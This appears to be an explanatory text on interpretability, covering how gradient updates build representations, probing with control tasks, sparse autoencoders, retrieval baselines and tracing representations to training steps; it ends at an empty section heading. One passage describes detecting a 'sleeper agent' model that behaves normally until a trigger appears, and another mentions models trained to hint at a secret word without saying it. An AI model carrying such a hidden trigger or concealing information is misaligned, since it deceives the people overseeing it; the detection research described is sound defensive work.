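# Tracing a Model's Representations Back to the Training That Produced Them

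## How training builds representations, and the question of where they come from

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. A model's inner workings develop through training, a long series of small adjustments that each depend on particular pieces of data. Most interpretability research examines the parts of a trained model. A smaller body of work investigates which adjustments, and which data, produced a particular internal representation.

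### A small network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another list. Suppose a network has to tell trucks from cars using two measurements, the height of the vehicle and the area of its windows. A tall truck with small windows comes in as $x = (2, 1)$ and a low car with large windows as $x = (1, 2)$. The first layer multiplies this list by a weight matrix, a table of numbers with one row for each number the layer puts out, and then replaces any negative result with zero:

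$$h = \sigma(Wx), \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The function $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. For the truck, the first row gives $2 - 1 = 1$ and the second row gives $1$, so $h = (1, 1)$. For the car, the rows give $-1$ and $2$, so $h = (0, 2)$. Each number in $h$ is an activation, and $h$ is the layer's representation of that vehicle. A second layer turns the representation into a score by subtracting the second activation from the first. A positive score means "truck" and a negative one means "car". The car scores $-2$, which is correct, but the truck scores $0$, so the network cannot yet classify it.

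Larger networks repeat this pattern many times, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. In *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process*, Pfahler and Morik (2021) worked with an image classifier with sixteen layers of weights that sorts small photographs into ten classes. In a language model, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and every layer has a separate list of activations for each token.

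### Training as a sum of small changes

A network's weights usually start out random. The training program then repeats one step. It takes an example, computes the network's output and measures the error with a number called the loss. It also computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for every weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Finally it moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction. This procedure is gradient descent. With $\theta$ for the weights, $\eta$ for the step size and $\ell$ for the loss on the example of step $t$, the rule is

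$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell^{(t)}$$

In the small network, let the target score be $1$ for trucks and $-1$ for cars, let the loss be half the squared distance from the target, and let the step size be $0.05$. To keep the arithmetic short, only the first layer changes. One step on the truck gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & -0.95 \\ -0.1 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix}$$

The truck's representation moves from $(1, 1)$ to $(1.25, 0.75)$ and its score rises from $0$ to $0.5$. The car's representation also moves, from $(0, 2)$ to $(0, 1.8)$, although the step did not use the car. Every input passes through the same weights, so a correction for one example alters the representations of others.

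The program then takes a step on the car, which adds $(-0.04, -0.08)$ to the second row of $W$. If the car had come first, the same rule would have added $(-0.05, -0.10)$, because the gradient depends on the current weights. The order of the data therefore affects the weights, even in a network this small.

After $T$ steps, the weights of a layer are the starting weights plus the sum of all the changes:

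$$W^{(T)} = W^{(0)} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta^{(t)}$$

Pfahler and Morik build a method on this identity, though their equation leaves out the starting weights, which must be added for the sum to be exact. Their image classifier was trained for 11,685 steps. The identity also holds for optimisers such as Adam, in which each change depends on earlier gradients as well as the current one. For these, $\Delta^{(t)}$ is the difference between the weights before and after the step. The sum does not show what the network would have become without a given step, because the later steps would then have been different too.

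### Training events and checkpoints

A training event is anything in training that changes the weights and that a researcher can single out. The smallest is one update. Most training programs compute each update from a set of examples called a batch, so the batch can count as the event. A single photograph can also be an event, spread over all the steps in which it appears. In Pfahler and Morik's experiment, the program went through the whole collection of photographs 35 times.

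Events can also be much larger. A group of similar documents can be treated as one event, even if they are scattered through the training data. For example, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) found in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* that documents full of repeated structure, such as LaTeX and XML files, sped up the formation of one kind of component in language models. The largest events are stages of training, such as the early stretch in which a language model bases its predictions mostly on how frequent each token is.

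A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Pythia is a family of language models with public training data and public checkpoints from throughout training. A researcher can compare two neighbouring checkpoints to see that something changed between them, but finding which data caused the change also requires the weight updates or an estimate of their effects.

### Units and directions

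To ask where a representation came from, a researcher has to specify which part of it they mean. A unit is any part of a network that a researcher chooses to study. The simplest is a neuron, one position in a layer's list of activations. In the small network, the second neuron initially measures only window area. Neurons in large networks seldom respond to only one thing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that activates for images of both cats and cars. One proposed explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they must spread the concepts over overlapping combinations of neurons.

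Researchers therefore often study directions, which are vectors in the space of activations. They take a direction's presence in a representation to stand for a concept. To measure how strongly it is present, they multiply each entry of the representation by the matching entry of the direction and add up the results. The score in the small network is this measurement along the direction $(1, -1)$. After the first update, the score is $0.5$ for the truck and $-1.8$ for the car. Barez and colleagues cite a direction for refusal in language models. Moving the activations along it makes a model more or less likely to turn down a request. They add that such a direction may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal.

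Finding directions without choosing the concepts beforehand takes another tool. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rebuilds each representation as a weighted sum of directions from a long list,

$$h \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

where $m$ is larger than the number of activations in $h$ and most of the weights $z_i$ are zero for any one input. In its standard form, training penalises both the error of the reconstruction and the total size of the $z_i$, which keeps the number of active directions low. Each direction $d_i$ is an SAE feature. For a layer with 500 activations, an autoencoder with an expansion factor of eight would have 4,000 of them. One might be active where "bank" means a financial institution and inactive where it means the side of a river. People attach such labels afterwards, by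 looking at the inputs on which a feature is most active. The features also depend partly on the tool: Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to evidence that sparse autoencoders with different random starting weights can learn different features.

Attention heads are another kind of unit, which move information between tokens in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. For a given position in the text, a head computes how well each available position matches it, turns these matches into weights that add up to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current representation. A previous-token head, for instance, puts most of its weight on the token immediately before the current one.

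An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. If a text contains A B and later A again, the head raises the probability that B comes next. In an article that has mentioned "Anna Kowalczyk", a second "Anna" makes "Kowalczyk" likely, even if the name never occurred in the training data. The mechanism needs two heads in succession. First, a previous-token head records at each position which token came before it. Then, at the second A, the induction head attends to the position whose record matches A, which is the position that holds B.

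Induction heads come up often in research on training because their function is easy to measure and they appear at an identifiable point. Barez and colleagues, summarising 2022 work by Olsson and colleagues, report that they appeared roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training in the models studied. Before this window, the models were no better at predicting a sequence when it had already occurred earlier in the text.

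### Three questions about one representation

When an image classifier processes a photograph of a truck, one of its middle layers computes a representation of the photograph. Researchers can ask what this representation encodes, what the model uses it for, and why the model came to have it.

To find out what a layer encodes, researchers commonly train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from the layer's activations. One probe might easily separate trucks from cars, and another might recover the brightness of the sky from the same layer. A representation can carry information that no later layer uses, so researchers test for use by altering the activations and observing the output. Removing the difference between trucks and cars might ruin the classification, while removing the brightness of the sky might change nothing.

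Neither test shows where a representation came from. In parts of Pfahler and Morik's classifier, photographs of trucks taught the network to represent trucks, as one would expect. In the tenth layer, however, they found that photographs of cars strongly influenced the representation of a truck. They give a plausible reason why images of another class can matter, which is that when the network misclassifies such an image during training, the resulting update corrects the weights. So the layer can encode trucks, and the model can use that encoding to answer "truck", even if the encoding came in good part from training on photographs of cars.

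The finding has limits. Pfahler and Morik define influence as how far an update's contribution points along the final representation. They illustrated the effect of cars with selected images and plots, but did not retrain the network without cars to see whether the layer would have turned out worse.

Biderman and colleagues draw a similar distinction for behaviour, between why a model did something on a given input and why it developed the behaviour at all. They grant that answering the first question is useful for things like product assurance and compliance, but they consider it scientifically limited. In one of their examples, the image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". OpenAI responded by secretly adding words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but didn't change the association inside the model. A fix like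 this doesn't explain where the association came from, though that doesn't mean every fix has to wait for an explanation. From here on, the subject is why a model came to have a representation.

### What "at a given point" can mean

An answer about origins holds for a representation at some point, and the word "point" covers three different things.

The representation being traced can be that of a single layer. For one photograph of a truck, Pfahler and Morik found that the most influential training images for the fourth layer were trucks at a similar angle. Cars were prominent for the layers after that, and by the thirteenth layer the images were trucks from many angles. For the fourteenth layer, the images were sometimes a confusing mixture of classes, which they traced to very large updates at the start of training, when the network was still close to random.

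The question can also be about how a model represents a particular input. The images that shaped its representation of a truck may differ from those that shaped its representation of a bird, which the same experiments showed was influenced by images of planes. An attention head is harder to tie to one input because it operates on many texts, so Chen and colleagues measure its behaviour over a set of test sequences.

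Finally, it can mean a moment of training. An induction head present at 6 billion tokens may have no counterpart at 2 billion. Barez and colleagues report that the directions of features keep drifting after their meaning has settled, and that some induction heads later take on another function. An explanation that is correct for one checkpoint may therefore be wrong for the next.

### The research and its names

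Research on why models come to have their representations goes by several names. Training data attribution scores training examples by their effect on something the model does, often with influence functions, which estimate that effect without retraining. Developmental interpretability studies the stages through which a network's structure forms, and much of its mathematics comes from a branch of learning theory that studies the geometry of the loss. Barez and colleagues use "interpretability across time" for the programme of Biderman and colleagues, which aims to understand training well enough to predict a model's properties and change them during training. Pfahler and Morik use "tracing the training process" to mean storing every update and splitting a representation into the contributions of each. Mechanistic data attribution, the method of Chen and colleagues, applies influence functions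 to single neurons, attention heads and SAE features.

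## Starting from a hypothesis and starting from the data

A researcher can study a network by choosing a concept, such as grammatical tense, and searching for the part that represents it. They can also split the network into parts and then work out what each one represents. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls the first approach "concept-based interpretability" and the second "reverse engineering". The same choice comes up in questions about training. A researcher can ask which documents taught the model about tense, or they can ask which documents shaped a particular neuron without assuming what it represents.

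### A probing study from start to finish

Probing is a common way to start from a hypothesis. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes it as two separate steps. The model finishes training first, and the probe then learns from the model's representations without training the model further.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, chose part of speech as the property. Their labelled data came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences in which every word has one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. They ran the sentences through ELMo, a language model from 2018, and took the first layer's representation $h$ of each word. Their simplest probe is linear:

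$$\hat{z} = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

The probe learns the matrix $A$ and the list $b$. The softmax function turns the resulting 45 scores into the probabilities $\hat{z}$, one for each tag. The probe chose the right tag for 97.2% of words in sentences outside its training set.

A probe's accuracy needs a baseline for comparison. Belinkov mentions two common ones: a classifier that always predicts the most frequent label, and a probe trained on a network with random weights. The second is harder to beat, because probes recover significant information even from random features.

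Hewitt and Liang added a control task. They gave every distinct word a random tag and kept that tag the same in every sentence, so that "walk" might count as an adverb throughout. Knowing grammar is no help with random tags, and a probe can succeed only by memorising which tag goes with which word. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}$$

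The linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units did slightly better on the real tags, at 97.3%, but it also got 92.8% of the random ones right, for a selectivity of 4.5. A probe that can memorise so much of the vocabulary might reach 97.3% without using much information from ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units lowered accuracy on the random tags to 80.6% and left accuracy on the real tags almost unchanged.

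The choice of measure can also reverse a conclusion about the model. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes each word's identity easier to read, which helps a probe memorise.

### What the hypothesis buys and what it costs

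Stating the property in advance makes it possible for a test to show that the claim is wrong. If the linear probe had scored no better on real tags than on random ones, the result would have counted against the hypothesis about ELMo, and deciding afterwards that the layer encoded something else would not have changed that.

A named concept is also enough when the aim is to detect something. Barez and colleagues describe 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. MacDiarmid's team took simple prompts in which an assistant answers yes or no to a question about whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average activations for one answer from those for the other. The resulting direction separated inputs with the trigger from normal ones with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen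 input with the trigger scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. The detector doesn't require an explanation of the mechanism behind the behaviour.

The most obvious drawback of starting from a hypothesis is that a probe finds only what someone thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. People might do such sums by carrying digits, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. A probe for carried digits would not have led anyone to that method.

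A second problem is that the probe may learn the task itself, and controls reduce this risk without removing it. One control gives each word a fixed random tag. The reasoning is that a representation cannot contain random tags, so any success in predicting them must come from the probe. But a representation that preserves the identity of each word makes the tags easy to look up, even for a weak probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control, so the best model for the control is one that purely memorises. Belinkov points out that random tags suit properties of words and are hard to adapt to properties of whole sentences. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on random tags. By that measure it was the least selective of the probes compared,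 although other experiments in the same work suggested the opposite.

One alternative, from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), measures the length of the shortest code that can transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. Other researchers design the control around the shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states than with later ones, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers of main interest score higher than this control, with an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B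 and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Even a selective probe may find information that the model doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some of the models saw only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help them choose an answer. Probes still recovered tense from these models with 78 to 83% accuracy, compared with 80 to 83% for models trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

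Ravichander and colleagues also tested where the information came from. Each word in their models began with a vector produced by earlier training on other text. When the researchers replaced these vectors with random ones and trained the models again, the probe's accuracy for tense in the simplest model fell from 84% to 60%. Most of the probe's above-chance accuracy therefore came from the earlier training. Probing alone could show that the model encoded tense, but the researchers had to change the training to find the source.

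To test whether a model uses a direction $w$ that a probe has found, a researcher can erase it from the representation:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

After the first update of the small truck-and-car network, the truck's representation was $(1.25, 0.75)$ and the car's was $(0, 1.8)$. Erasing the direction $(1, -1)$ turns them into $(1, 1)$ and $(0.9, 0.9)$. Both vehicles now score zero and the network can't classify either, so it uses that direction. In a large model, an unchanged output is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues warn, a second copy of the information or another route through the network may preserve the behaviour.

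### Three grades of advance commitment

To use probing, a researcher must first choose a concept, a layer and a set of labels. Other methods require less, and the table sorts them by what the researcher must specify before starting.

| Named beforehand | A typical question | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| A concept | Where does the model represent tense? | Probing |
| An input, an output or a unit, but no concept | What does this neuron respond to? Which documents made this answer more likely? | Top-activating examples, influence functions |
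| No concept, input, output or unit | Which directions recur in this layer? Which kinds of change did the data cause? | Sparse autoencoders, gradient clustering |

Top-activating examples are the inputs on which a unit is most active. To collect them, a researcher chooses a unit, runs a large amount of text through the model and keeps the highest-scoring passages. Training a sparse autoencoder produces a whole list of directions, or features, without anyone choosing a unit first. A researcher who then looks up the top examples for one feature is still choosing a unit.

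Influence functions can also belong in either row, because they score training examples for whatever query the researcher supplies. If the query is a model's answer to one prompt, no concept is involved. If the query is a direction a probe found for a concept, as in some work on pretraining data, the attribution depends on the probe's hypothesis and is affected by the probe's faults.

Training data attribution is data-driven, in that its results are lists of training examples, but most of it still needs a question. The reason is visible in the form of the score, which has two arguments:

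$$s(z, q)$$

Here $z$ is a training example and $q$ is the query. Without $q$ there is nothing to rank, and a document near the top for one query may be near the bottom for another. Gradient clustering instead compares training examples with each other. If $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss on example $z$, a common measure of how similar two examples are is

$$\frac{g_z \cdot g_{z'}}{\lVert g_z \rVert\, \lVert g_{z'} \rVert}$$

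Some methods start from the data and use no query. They group examples that push the weights in similar directions. Gradient Atoms, a method for finding what a data set taught a model, is one of them.

A method that doesn't need a hypothesis doesn't necessarily tell us about training. A sparse autoencoder uses activations from the finished model, so its features carry no record of the updates that produced them. Among the methods already described, Pfahler and Morik's takes a photograph and a layer as its query and doesn't require a named concept. Chen and colleagues' method works for any attention head, but when they applied it to induction heads, they relied on an earlier discovery about what those heads do.

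### Describing neurons by the sentences that activate them

Probing requires a separate probe for each pair of a component and a property, so the work grows with the number of components and properties to check. This motivated Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda (2021), who wanted a way to inspect a model when there is no plausible hypothesis about what a component does. In *Exploratory Model Analysis Using Data-Driven Neuron Representations*, they studied BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 768 neurons each, or 9,216 in all. Testing each neuron for ten properties would take 92,160 probes.

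The researchers ran 82 million sentences from books, Wikipedia, tweets, film reviews and news through the model. For each neuron, they kept the 10,000 sentences with the highest average activation. A program then searched these sentences for frequent words and word patterns, and counted parts of speech and labels such as topic and sentiment. Finally, the researchers named some of the neurons by hand.

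For one neuron, 82.2% of the top sentences were from social media, with words like "lol" and "haha". For another, nouns made up 91.7% of the words in its top sentences, compared with 27.7% in the whole collection. The most frequent words in those sentences included "william", "john" and "edward", so "names of people" may describe the neuron better than "nouns", a difference that a probe for nouns would have missed.

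One drawback of the approach is the computing time it takes. Collecting the sentences took about ten hours on a server with eight graphics processors. Analyzing each neuron took about five minutes, so analyzing all 9,216 one after another would take about 32 days.

Oba and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions reflect structure that BERT acquired in training. They sorted the neurons into 12 clusters by the average content of their sentences, and counted how often a neuron's cluster matched its layer. The two matched 15.9% of the time in BERT and 9.6% in a version whose layers had random weights. Training made some difference, but the researchers call the overall performance low.

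A neuron's top sentences show what it responds to now but not which training data made it respond that way, which is their main shortcoming for questions of origin. The ranking depends only on the final weights, so it would be the same if BERT had never encountered any of these sentences in training.

### Retrieval as a rival to trained tools

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, asked whether trained interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders reveal anything that a search through the tools' own training data would not. This data consists of the activations and texts used to build the tool, not the data that trained the language model under study. Balasubramanian and Feizi suggest that a trained tool may work like a lossy database, a compressed copy of its examples that is missing some detail.

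Their alternative, called HARP, keeps the examples uncompressed. They ran about 3,900 documents through Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, and stored 26 million activations, each with the text around it. A second language model then works as an agent on a new activation $a$, without access to the text that produced it. The agent retrieves the stored activations most similar to $a$ and reads the texts beside them. If these have a common theme, such as music, it averages their activations into a direction $u$ of length one and removes that direction:

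$$a' = a - (a \cdot u)\,u$$

The agent then searches again with $a'$. With the general theme of music gone, the next results might be about artists or record charts.

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with a published sparse autoencoder and with an activation oracle, a language model that others had trained to answer questions about activations. In the secret-word task, developers had trained versions of Gemma to give hints about a word without saying it, and each tool had to name the word or something close to it.

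| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a named concept (AUROC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| The same, against closely related text only (AUROC) | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Naming the secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Telling which gender a model assumes its user has | 94% | 91% | 72% |

HARP also covered more of the main concepts in a passage than either of the other two methods. The oracle was better at naming the secret words, although the abstract claims that HARP outperforms both methods at eliciting secrets. But HARP came within seven points of the oracle with a single search per activation, which Balasubramanian and Feizi take as evidence that the oracle's success came largely from retrieval.

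These results make retrieval a serious baseline, but they don't show that trained tools contain nothing more. The autoencoder had learned from about a billion activations, so HARP's 26 million were a much smaller sample, not an uncompressed copy of the same data. HARP also relies on the general knowledge of the language model that reads the retrieved texts, and neither an autoencoder nor a simple search has that knowledge. Balasubramanian and Feizi read the results as a lower bound on what retrieval can do, and ask for benchmarks that require more than retrieval.

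### Whether exploration only hides its hypotheses

A critic of exploratory methods can argue that every such method needs a layer, a score and a rule for grouping or ranking, and that these choices determine which patterns can appear. People then read the top-ranked texts, and people can find a pattern in almost anything. On this view, the result rests on hypotheses that nobody wrote down and that, unlike the hypothesis behind a probe, were never tested.

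The claim about choices is correct, as Oba and colleagues' study illustrates. They scored each sentence by a neuron's average activation over its tokens. Averages over a few tokens tend to be more extreme than averages over many, so this score may favour short sentences whatever the neuron responds to. For all eight neurons they describe in detail, the top sentences are shorter on average than those in the whole collection, which average 18.9 tokens. The top sentences for one of the eight, their "short sentence neuron", average 3.5 tokens, and part of its apparent specialisation could come from the score. The neurons' names also depended on the labels available. The program could find a social media neuron because each sentence had a label for its source.

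But choosing a layer or a score narrows the possible answers without supplying one, and it leaves far more open than a probe for nouns does. The program found people's names even though nobody had told it to look for them.

The worry about reading patterns into text is better supported. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among 164,246 sentences from the question site Quora, those that activated it most strongly seemed to be about song titles, but the top ones among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia had nothing to do with songs. Someone who had read only the Quora sentences could have confidently mislabeled the neuron. According to a survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), the neurons examined in the 2021 paper showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four data sets, though the paper also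 found meaningful directions that held across data sets.

The usual reply is that researchers can use exploration to generate hypotheses and then test them separately. Sharkey and colleagues build this into reverse engineering, where researchers first write a description and then test it as a separate step. Barez and colleagues recommend the same for features that seem to exist in only one of two models, and they would also treat probing mainly as a source of hypotheses for causal tests. On this view, a hypothesis can come from any source, as long as a later test could still show it to be wrong.

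The reply succeeds only if the description is tested on data that played no part in forming it. The description "song titles" would have failed on the Wikipedia sentences, but it could have passed on more sentences from Quora. HARP's agent accepts a concept only if the theme disappears from the search results once the concept's direction is removed. This check is useful, but it relies on the same database and the same reader. The detection scores are better evidence because they come from separate, labelled examples.

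The test also has to match the claim. Testing a neuron on new text can show that it responds to people's names, and erasing its activity can show that the model uses it. Showing that certain documents produced the neuron requires changing the training, as Ravichander and colleagues did when they replaced the word vectors.

Testing more candidates also produces more false positives. If one in twenty useless descriptions passes a test by chance, about 460 of the descriptions of BERT's 9,216 neurons would pass even if all of them were useless. Researchers who explore widely therefore need to use a stricter test than those who start with a single hypothesis, or retest what passes on fresh data.

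Testing cannot make up for what the exploration missed. HARP initially did badly on summaries of US Congress bills because its documents included too little legal text. The results recovered after Balasubramanian and Feizi added more legal text, but they knew that the passages were bills. If the activation's origin had been unknown, they could not have known which documents to add.

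## Adding up a representation from its training updates

A layer's final weights are its starting weights plus every change training made to them. Pfahler and Morik use this sum to calculate how much each change adds to the representation of a chosen input.

### Splitting a layer's output

The method works with the product $Wx$ of a layer's weights and its input, before the layer applies its nonlinearity (in the small truck-and-car network, replacing negative numbers with zero). Researchers call this product the pre-activation. If $W_0$ is the matrix at the start of training and $D_t$ is the change at step $t$, then

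$$Wx = W_0x + \sum_{t=1}^{T} D_t x$$

Here $x$ is the input that the layer receives in the finished network. Each $D_t x$ is a list of numbers as long as the pre-activation itself, and it is the contribution of step $t$. Pfahler and Morik turn it into a single score by taking its inner product with the final pre-activation, the same calculation that measures a direction in a representation:

$$\gamma_t = (D_t x) \cdot (Wx)$$

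The score is positive if the contribution points the same way as the final pre-activation and negative if it points the other way. If several steps used the same training example, the method adds up their scores.

If the starting weights, which Pfahler and Morik's formula leaves out, get a score too, all the scores add up to the squared length of the pre-activation:

$$(W_0x)\cdot(Wx) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma_t = (Wx)\cdot(Wx) = \lVert Wx \rVert^2$$

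Suppose a layer receives $x = (1, 1)$, its starting weights turn this into $(0.1, 0.1)$, and training takes three steps. The cosine in the last column is the score divided by the lengths of the contribution and the pre-activation, so it measures only direction.

| Source | Contribution | Score | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Step 1 | (1, 0) | 1.6 | 0.94 |
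| Step 2 | (1, 0.5) | 1.9 | 0.99 |
| Step 3 | (−0.5, 0) | −0.8 | −0.94 |
| Total | (1.6, 0.6) | 2.92 | |

The scores add up to the squared length of $(1.6, 0.6)$, which is $2.56 + 0.36 = 2.92$. Without the starting weights, they would add up to only 2.70. The gap is small here, but it would be large in a layer whose weights barely moved during training.

### What a score measures

A high score means that a step pushed the pre-activation towards its final value, but a step can improve the model and still have a negative score. In the small truck-and-car network, the car's pre-activation starts at $(-1, 2)$. The step on the truck adds $(0.2, -0.2)$ and the step on the car adds $(0, -0.2)$, so it ends at $(-0.8, 1.6)$. The scores of the two steps are $-0.48$ and $-0.32$. Yet both steps helped, moving the network's output for the car from $-2$ to $-1.8$ and then to $-1.6$, towards the target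 of $-1$. The starting weights had overshot the target, and training reduced the error by shrinking the representation.

The score also has two limitations. A contribution at right angles to the final pre-activation scores zero, however large it is and however much later layers depend on it. The score also counts entries that the nonlinearity then sets to zero. In the car's first pre-activation, the entry $-1$ accounts for 1 of the squared length of 5, but the next layer receives a zero in its place.

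### Batches and ghost samples

The derivation is simplest when each step uses one training example. Most training programs use batches because they are much faster, so the stored change $D_t$ combines the effects of all the examples in the batch. Pfahler and Morik report that dividing the score for $D_t$ equally among those examples gives unusable values with ordinary mixed batches.

They therefore built each batch from images of a single class, so that a score could be traced to a class, such as "truck", even if not to a particular photograph.

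This caused a problem with batch normalisation, which rescales each activation using its mean and spread over the batch. In a mixed batch, it keeps the activations in a convenient range and preserves the differences between classes. But when the batch contains only trucks, it magnifies the small differences between them, which the network should be learning to ignore.

To solve this, Pfahler and Morik added "ghost samples", images drawn from all the classes. The network includes them when computing the mean and spread, but not the loss. In the image experiment, each batch of 128 images contained 40 ghosts, four from each of the ten classes. The single-class images together had only as much weight in the mean and spread as one ghost.

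Even with this repair, ghost samples still have some effect on the update, because they change the activations used to compute it. Each image in a single-class batch also gets an equal share of the batch's score, even if some contributed more than others. And because the method changes how the network trains, it can't explain a network already trained in the usual way.

### The experiments of 2021

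Pfahler and Morik trained a VGG-16 image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs. VGG-16 is a common design with 13 convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, and three fully connected layers. The classifier labeled 82% of the test images correctly, which was below the best results of the time but good enough for a demonstration.

For each layer, they plotted the distribution of the cosines of all the steps, with a separate curve for each class and more weight for larger contributions. In the fourth layer the curves looked much alike. In the thirteenth, for a photograph of a truck, the curve for trucks had a clear peak at high values. The plots for the middle layers also showed that related classes, such as cars and trucks, influenced each other. Such plots can be useful where the training data is private, because they provide an explanation without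 showing any individual example.

The definition of the score suggests why the large early updates could make the top images for the fourteenth layer so confusing. The program computed these updates for the inputs the layer was receiving at the time, when the layers before it had barely begun to learn. But the score multiplies the updates by the input the layer receives at the end of training. A large early update can score highly because it happens to line up with this later input.

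The second experiment used ogbg-ppa, a collection of graphs whose nodes are proteins and whose edges are associations between them. The task is to tell which of 37 groups of organisms a graph comes from. A network with five graph layers, which pass information between neighbouring nodes, reached 71.5% accuracy. Among the layers that Pfahler and Morik traced, the plots showed almost no difference between the classes except in the last two, which suggested that the network was gaining little from its depth. They trained a second network with a single graph layer, and it reached 71%.

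This is the strongest result in the paper because a new training run tested a hypothesis drawn from the plots. But the hypothesis was about the network's design, not the influence of the training data.

Storing every update was expensive:

| | CIFAR-10 | ogbg-ppa |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 129 MB | 7.1 MB |
| Updates stored | 11,685 | 278,500 |
| Disk space | 1.5 TB | 1.9 TB |
| Increase in training time | 453% | 54% |
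| Time for one explanation | 10 minutes | 66 minutes |

Loading the updates from disk takes up most of the time needed to explain an input, so explaining many inputs together takes less time per input. Pfahler and Morik stored the updates without compression and suggested that much of that storage was wasteful.

### Splitting a batch into single examples

For a fully connected layer there is an exact way to divide a batch. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, use a property of gradient descent whose mathematics dates from the 1960s. The change that one example makes to a layer is the product of two lists: the input $x_i$ that the layer received for that example, and an error signal $e_i$, which gives the correction to each of the layer's outputs. The update for a batch is the sum of these products, so its contribution to a new input $x$ is

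$$D_t x = \sum_{i \in \text{batch}} e_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

Each example contributes its correction, multiplied by the similarity between its input and the new one. In the small network, the step on the truck has the input $(2, 1)$ and the error signal $(0.05, -0.05)$. The inner product of the truck's input with the car's, $(1, 2)$, is 4, so the contribution to the car is $4 \times (0.05, -0.05) = (0.2, -0.2)$, the same as before.

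With this formula, batches don't have to be single-class, provided that the program saves the inputs and error signals during training. Storing these can also take less space than storing the updates. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, an update has a million numbers, while the inputs and error signals for one example have 2,000 in total. Irie and colleagues also keep the starting weights in their equation.

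They recorded the inputs to every layer of a small network while it learned to recognise handwritten digits. The network trained for 3,000 steps on batches of 128, which gave 384,000 stored inputs per layer. For each test image, they added up its similarities to the stored inputs for each digit. When the network classified an image correctly, the digit with the largest total matched the network's answer 75% of the time in the first layer and 85% in the last. When the network was wrong, the digit with the largest total in the last layer matched the network's answer 60% of the time and the true digit 21%.

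The similarities therefore track what the network does, including its mistakes. The other half of the formula is the error signals, which Irie and colleagues left out of this analysis. When they weighted the similarities by the size of the error signals, they found no consistent pattern. An image can be very similar to the input and still contribute almost nothing if the network already classified it well, because its error signal was then close to zero.

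A second experiment trained a network on the digits and then on pictures of clothing. The network's accuracy on the digits fell from 97% to 45%. In one case, it classified an image of a 1 as a 3. In the last layer, the image was most similar overall to the stored inputs for dresses, which are class 3 in the clothing data. The sum still included all the contributions from the digits, but the contributions from the clothing now interfered with them.

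Irie and colleagues also trained a small recurrent language model, which reads text one word at a time, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For a sentence about a warship that began "Her principal", the three most similar places in the training text were all in articles about warships and had similar wording. A sentence with the same structure about the singer Nina Simone was not among them. This example is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

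### Tracing neurons in a small language model

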